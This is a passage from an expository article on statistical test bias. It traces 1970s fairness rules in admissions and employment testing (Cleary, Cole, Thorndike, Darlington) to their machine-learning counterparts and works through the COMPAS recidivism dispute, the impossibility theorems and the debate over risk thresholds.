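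In the example above, halving the random error would raise sensitivity to 92% for the majority and 87% for the minority, and positive predictive value to 92% and 83%. Errors far from the cutoff rarely change a decision, so adding questions with difficulty near the cutoff would achieve most of this improvement. But halving random error usually takes about four times as many questions at that level, and some gap between the groups would remain. Each institution would also need questions suited to its own cutoff.

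The method also reduces only errors in measuring ability. Even a perfect measure of ability might have a correlation of only 0.5 with grades, since grades also depend on effort, health and luck. Case B could describe such a test, and the groups' true positive rates would still be unequal.

### Measurement error and overprediction

Many studies since Cleary's have found that a common regression line overpredicts the performance of Black and Hispanic people, and some researchers have concluded that tests favor these groups. But random error alone can produce the same pattern, as Linn and Werts had warned and as the two parallel lines above show.

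The effect is small for a reliable test. The table is for a measurement-invariant test with a validity of 0.5 and a gap of one standard deviation in average scores.

| Reliability | Distance between the groups' lines, in standard deviations of performance |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 |

The relevant reliability is the test's reliability among actual applicants. Borsboom and colleagues point out that students choose colleges partly by their SAT scores, so applicants to one college are more alike than the general population. If the test has a reliability of 0.95 in the general population and the standard deviation of scores is half as large among a college's applicants, its reliability among them is only 0.80.

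A test can be biased against the minority even when the common line overpredicts their performance. This follows from the argument in *The absence of underprediction does not imply the absence of measurement bias* (Wicherts and Millsap, 2009). In the earlier example, suppose the test takes 0.1 points off every minority member's score. Minority members still perform 0.06 units worse than majority members with the same score, so the common line overpredicts their performance even though the test understates their ability. The line underpredicts their performance only if the deduction exceeds 0.25 points.

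### How reliably studies detect differences between lines

By 2010 most personnel psychologists agreed that different groups' regression lines rarely differ in slope, and that differences in intercept (the height of the line) usually mean overprediction for minorities. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, challenged both conclusions. They simulated about 16 billion samples, covering more than three million combinations of sample size, reliability, group differences and true bias.

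Studies usually miss differences in slope. Under conditions typical of general ability tests, with samples of 100 to 1,000 people, a true slope difference that explained 1% of the variation in performance was statistically significant in only 14% of samples. An intercept difference of the same size was significant in 74%. On average, the estimated slope effect was a tenth of its true size, while the estimated intercept effect was almost twice its true size.

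Two mechanisms inflate the intercept difference. One is the random error that Linn and Werts described. With a validity of 0.5, a reliability of 0.8, a minority share of 20% and a gap of one standard deviation, 12% of studies of 250 people would find a significant intercept difference even if ability predicted performance identically in both groups. For studies of 1,500 people, the figure would be 46%. The usual significance test is supposed to give false alarms 5% of the time.

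The other mechanism is selection. Suppose two groups' lines start at the same point but one is steeper. If a study includes only people above a cutoff, its data cover only the range where the lines have already separated, so a difference in slope may look like a difference in height.

The first kind of finding is a false alarm under some definitions of bias but not others. Cleary's definition concerns actual scores, including their measurement error, and a college that predicts grades from those scores with one regression line for both groups will overpredict the minority's grades. The finding is misleading only as evidence that the test favors minority members over majority members of equal ability.

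Even a large sample can still be too small to detect a difference in slopes. In 1999, Rotundo and Sackett found no slope difference between 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers who took the General Aptitude Test Battery, the federal job test. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that the study had only a 10% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in its own data, between validities of 0.15 and 0.10. They argued that small differences matter because using one regression line for both groups when their lines differ would wrongly reject about 250 of the 1,212 Black workers.

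The 250 come from a method in Aguinis and Smith (2007), *Understanding the Impact of Test Validity and Bias on Selection Errors*, which counts people who score between the cutoff from the common line and the cutoff from their own group's line. This count can make a minor difference look serious. At a validity of 0.15, the line is so flat that a change of 0.03 standard deviations in predicted performance moves the cutoff by 0.2 standard deviations. Most people between the cutoffs are predicted to perform very close to the required level, so their chance of meeting it is only slightly better than even.

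### Newer evidence and disputes

Mattern and Patterson (2013), researchers at the College Board, which owns the SAT, replied with real data in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*. They analyzed more than 475,000 students who entered college between 2006 and 2008 and found that a common regression line consistently overpredicted Black students' grades.

Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, then used the same data to examine measurement and prediction together, comparing Black and white students in 247 entering classes. The Black students' regression line was on average 0.19 grade points lower before adjustment for measurement error and 0.17 lower after it, so random error explains little of the overprediction. The number of classes with a significant difference fell proportionally more, from 153 to 114. Slopes differed significantly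 at the 0.1% level in about a tenth of the classes, with or without the adjustment. For Hispanic students, the average gap was 0.10 grade points before the adjustment and 0.09 after it.

The data also contained signs of measurement bias. Black students scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on SAT mathematics than white students with the same general ability, and Hispanic students scored about a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The writing test had almost no such difference.

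These estimates depend on the assumption that the critical reading test measures everyone alike, because the model requires a fixed point of comparison. If that test were biased too, the estimates would miss part of the bias. The model also assumes that a single ability underlies all three tests. If Black students had received weaker teaching in mathematics than in reading, a real difference in mathematical skill could appear as bias.

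*Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, a 2023 paper by Aguinis and Culpepper, reviews a sharper disagreement about predicting job performance. In 2020, Berry and colleagues combined 305 samples and concluded that cognitive ability tests often underpredict Hispanic workers' performance. In 2023, Sackett, Zhang and Berry analyzed 119 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery and concluded that tests overpredict it, though this result depends on the statistical corrections.

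The corrections matter because the usual studies test people who already have the job, whose scores vary less than applicants' scores. A test underpredicts the lower-scoring group's performance if the gap in performance is smaller than the gap in scores multiplied by the validity. Suppose the gap is 0.8 standard deviations in scores and 0.2 in performance. At a validity of 0.3, the predicted performance gap is 0.24, so the test underpredicts the lower-scoring group's performance. At a validity of 0.2, the predicted gap is 0.16, so the test overpredicts it.

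Sackett and colleagues did not correct the score gap, arguing that most of the studies had tested existing employees and showed no sign that the gap had narrowed. Oh and colleagues objected that employers had rarely hired those employees at random. Sackett's group answered that researchers usually lack the information needed for a correction, because the original studies seldom report how employers chose their workers.

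Researchers also disagree about how to summarize the SAT results. In 2022, Dahlke and Sackett measured the average size of the prediction errors and concluded that the errors are small and are mostly overpredictions of minority students' grades. Aguinis and Culpepper asked which regression model best predicts grades for students outside the sample used to fit it. They compared 29,734 Black students with 304,372 white students, and 35,681 Latino students with 308,818 white students, and found that both intercepts and slopes differed between groups. They urged researchers to stop debating whether such differences exist and to study their causes instead.

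## The same error-rate measures in machine learning

From about 2011, computer scientists began to define fairness for programs that learn from past data to predict outcomes for people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Many of their definitions were rules from the 1970s under new names. Hutchinson and Mitchell explain that the mathematics carries over because predictions from tests and from these programs have the same parts. A test question corresponds to a feature, a piece of information about a person such as income or the number of previous arrests. A test score is usually a weighted sum of answers, and simple prediction programs compute a weighted sum of features. In both cases, an institution has a score, a cutoff and an outcome that it learns only later.

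### The old rules and their later names

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) called the new field's terminology "wildly inconsistent" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. Some conditions have three names, and the table gives one name for each condition.

| 1970s rule | Later counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Cole's conditional probability rule | Equality of opportunity | Exact |
| Petersen and Novick's combination of Cole's rule and its converse | Equalized odds | Exact for yes-or-no decisions |
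| Linn's equal success rate among the selected | Predictive parity | Exact |
| Cleary's regression definition | Calibration within groups | Exact if the criterion is pass or fail, otherwise close |
| Einhorn and Bass's equal risk rule | One risk threshold for everyone | Close |
| Darlington's equal scores for equal performers | Equalized odds, applied to scores | Exact for normal distributions |
| Darlington's equal average scores | Demographic parity | Loose |
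| Guion's equal chances for equal prospects | Individual fairness | Loose |
| Thorndike's constant ratio rule | None in common use | |

Cleary's definition compares the average performance of people from different groups who have the same score, while calibration compares their chance of a yes-or-no outcome. If the criterion is pass or fail, the average at each score is the share who pass, so the two conditions are the same. They can differ when the criterion is grades. In the earlier example, two groups share a prediction line but have spreads of 0.5 and 0.8 around it. Cleary's definition holds, but at a score of 500, 73% of the first group and 65% of the second would reach a C average.

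Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, whereas Darlington's fourth definition requires only equal average scores. Suppose scores in two groups are normally distributed with an average of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.7. A cutoff of 1 selects 16% of the first group and 8% of the second, although the correlation between group and score is zero, as Darlington's definition requires.

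Hutchinson and Mitchell found no machine learning name for Thorndike's ratio of people selected to people who would succeed, though a few technical methods use related constraints. A 1973 rule by Marshall Jones also lacks a direct counterpart. Jones ranked people by test score and by performance, and checked whether each group had the same share of the top places in both rankings. In Case B, about ten of the 100 best performers would come from the minority, so Jones's rule would give the minority ten places.

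### Equality of opportunity in 2016

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) begins with two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. This could happen without malice if the lender had little data on the second group. Demographic parity would also rule out a perfect predictor whenever the groups had different repayment rates.

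Their alternative, equalized odds, lets a decision depend on group membership only through the actual outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, this means the true positive rate and the false positive rate must each be the same in every group. Equality of opportunity is a weaker version that covers only people with the good outcome, so people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one in every group. Cole had published this rule 43 years earlier, but their review of related work does not mention her.

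Their argument also resembles Cole's. Under either condition, they wrote, the burden of poor prediction falls on the decision maker, who can reduce it by collecting better data. They added a method that works on any existing classifier, meaning a program that sorts people into two classes. The method adjusts the classifier's decisions without changing the classifier itself, using different cutoffs for different groups and, where necessary, changing some decisions at random. Among all such adjustments, it finds the one with the smallest total loss from errors.

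Petersen and Novick had considered the same joint condition in 1976 and set it aside, partly because they believed it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this belief was mistaken. In Case B the base rates differ, yet Cole's cutoffs nearly equalize both error rates.

Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on criteria of this kind, which use only a person's group, outcome and score or decision. Two situations with different causes, which people might judge differently, can produce identical statistics, so an analyst cannot tell them apart from those statistics. Goldberger similarly could not settle the question of pay discrimination from salary data alone.

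### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published by the investigative news organization ProPublica in May 2016, compared the scores of people arrested in 2013 and 2014 with their later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above 4 as "higher risk". The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

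| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate: rated higher risk among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: rated low risk among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Not rearrested among those rated low risk | 65% | 71% |
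| Correct classifications | 64% | 67% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that these rates were the wrong test, and that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity because a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also rejected the charge of bias. They defended COMPAS as calibrated, since Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

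Some critics thought that ProPublica's cutoff was too low and that only scores above 7 should count as high risk. Chouldechova found that large differences in error rates remained at that cutoff. ProPublica had also tried the stricter cutoff and found that Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false high-risk rating.

The two sides also ran their regressions in opposite directions, like the two regression lines in Case B. ProPublica predicted the rating from race, holding constant age, sex, previous crimes and whether the person reoffended, and found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher rating. Flores and colleagues predicted reoffending from the score, and a score can pass their test while failing ProPublica's.

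In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that a processing mistake had raised the two-year reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. This hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, and including too many reoffenders does not change the share of reoffenders with a low rating. It did affect the reliability of the ratings: if the error rates stayed exactly the same, correcting the mistake would lower the share of defendants rated higher-risk who reoffended from 61% to about 52%.

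A more serious doubt concerns the criterion, as it did for Thorndike. Rearrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending, and police arrest Black people more often than white people for some of the same minor offenses. Suppose that 100 of the 1,369 Black defendants who were rated higher risk and later rearrested had done nothing for which police would have arrested a white defendant. The actual false positive rate for Black defendants would then be 48%, and their higher-risk ratings would be right 58% of the time instead of 63%. Both changes count against the tool, and nobody can tell from arrest records how many such defendants there were.

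### Predicting a harm instead of a success

In Case B the group with the higher base rate had more false positives, and these errors helped its members. COMPAS predicts rearrest, and a higher-risk rating can keep a defendant in jail. Black defendants have the higher base rate and also more false positives, but these errors harm them. White defendants have more false negatives, which help them.

The difference comes from what each field calls a positive. If two years without an arrest counts as success and a low-risk rating counts as selection, COMPAS shows the usual pattern of a selection test. The base rates of success are 49% for Black defendants and 61% for white defendants, and the group with the lower success rate has a larger share of its successful members rejected.

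| A low-risk rating treated as selection | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Cole: share selected among those who would succeed | 55% | 77% |
| Thorndike: number selected ÷ number who would succeed | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| Linn: share who succeed among the selected | 65% | 71% |

Cole's and Thorndike's rules both support ProPublica's complaint. Linn's rule slightly favors the opposite conclusion, since a low-risk rating was a little too generous to Black defendants. The Uniform Guidelines' four-fifths comparison, if it applied to courts, would also show an adverse impact, because 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants were rated low-risk.

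Chouldechova showed how unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment. Suppose sentencing guidelines allow six to eighteen months, and a judge gives the minimum to everyone rated low-risk and the maximum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is the twelve-month range multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. On ProPublica's figures, Black defendants in this category would serve about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants. Among people who would reoffend, the range is multiplied by the difference in true positive rates instead, and Black defendants would serve about 2.4 months longer.

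A high rating can also benefit the person rated. The federal courts use another score, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to decide which offenders need more help and supervision after conviction. If that help is useful, a false negative may harm the person more than a false positive would.

ProPublica's counts also show how equalized odds can increase errors. If a court had only the two ratings, the method of Hardt and colleagues would randomly change about 315 of the 2,174 higher-risk ratings of Black defendants to low risk, and about 310 of the 1,600 low-risk ratings of white defendants to higher risk. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 38% and a false negative rate of 38%. Total errors would rise from 2,147 to about 2,360, and a higher-risk rating would be right 63% of the time for Black defendants but 51% for white defendants. Few white defendants would accept having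 their rating raised at random. Separate cutoffs on the full ten-point scale would normally add fewer errors.

### What the impossibility theorems add to Darlington

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute had correct figures, but two proofs showed why their demands could not both be met. Chouldechova used the identity linking error rates to base rates to prove that a rating that is equally reliable for two groups cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates when the groups' base rates differ. On ProPublica's counts, equal reliability would make the ratio of false positive rate to true positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio is 1.4 times as high, because the higher-risk rating was somewhat more reliable for Black defendants.

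Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, except in special cases, a score cannot both be calibrated and give people with the same outcome equal average scores across groups. The exceptions are nearly the same as those to Darlington's 1971 result. His regression-based definition corresponds to calibration, and his definition based on equal scores for equal performers corresponds to the conditions on average scores. But he compared correlations, which describe only linear differences in averages and can miss unequal validity, as in Cole's Case C.

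Kleinberg and colleagues did not need to assume linear relationships or normal distributions. Their theorem covers any way of turning information about people, including group membership, into scores, even random assignment. It therefore applies to computer programs, tests and panels of human judges, and no improvement in technique short of perfect prediction can avoid it. Darlington's graph had hinted at their result for approximate fairness by showing that his definitions converge as validity rises, but only for his own formulas. However, his treatment covers performance on a continuous scale, while the two later proofs cover only yes-or-no outcomes.

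*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that calibration and equal error rates are compatible, although people often take these results to mean that a calibrated score must produce unequal error rates. In Case B under Cole's rule, for example, the test score means the same chance of success in both groups, and the college gets nearly equal error rates but gives up an equal success rate among the students it selects. An institution with a calibrated score can therefore choose equal error rates if it accepts different cutoffs for the two groups, which American law forbids in employment testing.

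### The objection from the distribution of risk

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue that the institution should not make that choice. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone, which is Einhorn and Bass's equal risk rule. Their formula for the threshold is the one Gross and Su derived in 1975 from the values of the four outcomes. Error rates differ under this policy for the same reason as in Case B, so Corbett-Davies and Goel consider a difference in error rates poor evidence of discrimination.

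They illustrated the harm of equalizing error rates with violent crime in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offenses. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, courts should detain defendants whose risk is above 25%. Equal false positive rates would instead require a threshold of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 text reverses these two numbers, but it also says that white defendants face the stricter rule, which requires the order given here.) Courts would then jail some white defendants below the 25% threshold and release some Black defendants above it. The victims of those released would often be Black, since most violent offenders know their victims. On these assumptions, equalizing false positive rates harms both groups.

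The false positive rate is also a poor guide to how well a score works for a group. In one study, a statistical model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% of the time for white defendants, yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. The researchers then deliberately made the model worse by grouping low-risk and high-risk Black defendants together and giving them all the group's average score. The false positive rates became equal when the model ranked Black defendants correctly only 57% of the time, little better than guessing. This is evidence against the hope that error-rate conditions will push institutions toward better data, at least when a condition covers only false positives. Equalized odds would have detected the change because it also compares false negative rates, and the worse model misses more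 reoffenders.

The false positive rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the score. If police in Broward County arrested another 500 Black people for minor drug offenses, and all of them received low ratings and did not reoffend, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to 35%. No one already in the data would get a different rating, and 500 more people would have been jailed.

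Corbett-Davies and Goel are nearly as critical of calibration. A bank could score loan applicants by neighborhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white people in the same neighborhood defaulted equally often, the scores would be calibrated, and the bank could use them to refuse reliable Black applicants who lived in poor areas. Darlington's graph includes an extreme case of the same weakness, a "test" that consists only of race yet satisfies the regression definition.

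They also found that COMPAS was miscalibrated for women. Fewer than half of the women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men who did. By Cleary's definition the tool was biased against women, and correcting the bias would require a separate scale for each sex. Northpointe sold a version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

The case for a single threshold depends on accurate risk estimates, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that biased arrest data can distort them. They advise predicting violent crime, for which arrests are probably less biased. They also accept that detention might harm Black communities more than white ones, which could justify different thresholds. Their disagreement with defenders of error-rate measures is therefore partly about facts. A difference in estimated risk that comes from how police make arrests does not justify unequal error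 rates.

Another reply is that the problem shrinks as prediction improves. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proved that, for well-behaved data, the problem is smaller for more accurate classifiers, up to a fixed margin. In Case B, too, raising the test's validity narrows the gap in error rates. But risk scores for reoffending are far from accurate, so courts can't rely much on this reply.

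Another option is to use error rates to find problems without requiring them to be equal across groups. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness and machine learning, recommends this because moving cutoffs only reallocates a fixed supply of good and bad outcomes. In New York City, missing a court date for a low-level offense led automatically to an arrest warrant. A clearer summons form and text-message reminders cut the rate of missed dates from 41% to 26%. These changes prevented many warrants, whereas a risk score with equal error rates would only have changed who received them.

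The same chapter also questions the threshold. In a 2021 study, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between spending time in detention and becoming the victim of a crime, and concluded from the answers that pretrial detention is almost never justified. If that is right, a 25% threshold is unfair to everyone above it, regardless of the error rates.

Public opinion does not clearly favor either side. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate three versions of a program that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Two versions were equally accurate for both races, one at the level of the better-served race and the other at the average level. The third kept the existing gap. Participants preferred equal accuracy unless they saw a gap between programs trained on each race separately, in which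 case they tended to rate the version that kept the gap as fairer.

However, the paper is inconsistent about why. Its abstract says people accepted gaps especially when the gaps matched an imbalance in the training data, while its introduction says they accepted such gaps less. The participants came mostly from technical mailing lists and data science groups, and they judged overall accuracy. Overall accuracy can hide the errors in dispute, as in Case B, where the single cutoff is more accurate for the minority.

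### Ideas from testing that machine learning did not adopt

Machine learning researchers knew some of the testing profession's work. Chouldechova noted in 2017 that testing specialists already accepted calibration as a standard and called a calibrated instrument free from predictive bias. Cleary's definition had survived in professional standards, but Cole's had dropped out of use, and computer scientists had to reinvent it.

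In 2019, Hutchinson and Mitchell listed other ideas that the new field had missed, including differential item functioning, a method for finding biased test questions. A lender could do something similar by comparing the incomes of different groups among borrowers to whom its program gives the same chance of repayment. A large difference would show where to look for a cause, but it would not prove bias, because the groups may differ in savings or debts that offset the difference in income.

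Testing specialists had also argued about whether fairness belongs to a test or to its use. Calibration describes a score, but error rates also depend on the cutoff, so a program with equal error rates across groups at the cutoff its designers chose may have unequal ones at the cutoff a court or bank adopts. Hutchinson and Mitchell found that machine learning researchers had mostly left the distinction between a test and its use implicit.

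They also found almost no use of correlations as fairness criteria in machine learning, although correlations are much easier to estimate than full statistical independence. Darlington's formulas, for all their limits, let an analyst compare several definitions on one scale. Hutchinson and Mitchell extended them with a single adjustable number, λ:

r_CX = r_CY × (r_XY)^λ

Setting λ to −1 gives Cleary's definition, 0 gives Thorndike's, and 1 gives equal scores for equal performers. Values in between are compromises. They proposed a similar scale for yes-or-no decisions, based on the quantity

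(TP + λ₁FP) / (TP + λ₂FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives in a group. If λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0, requiring the same value in every group gives Linn's rule. If λ₁ is 0 and λ₂ is 1, it gives Cole's, and if both are 1, it gives Thorndike's. Thorndike's ratio, which has no successor of its own, therefore lies between the measure that Northpointe defended and the kind that ProPublica used. Hutchinson and Mitchell did not recommend any particular setting, and the choice of λ would raise the same questions of value as Darlington's k.
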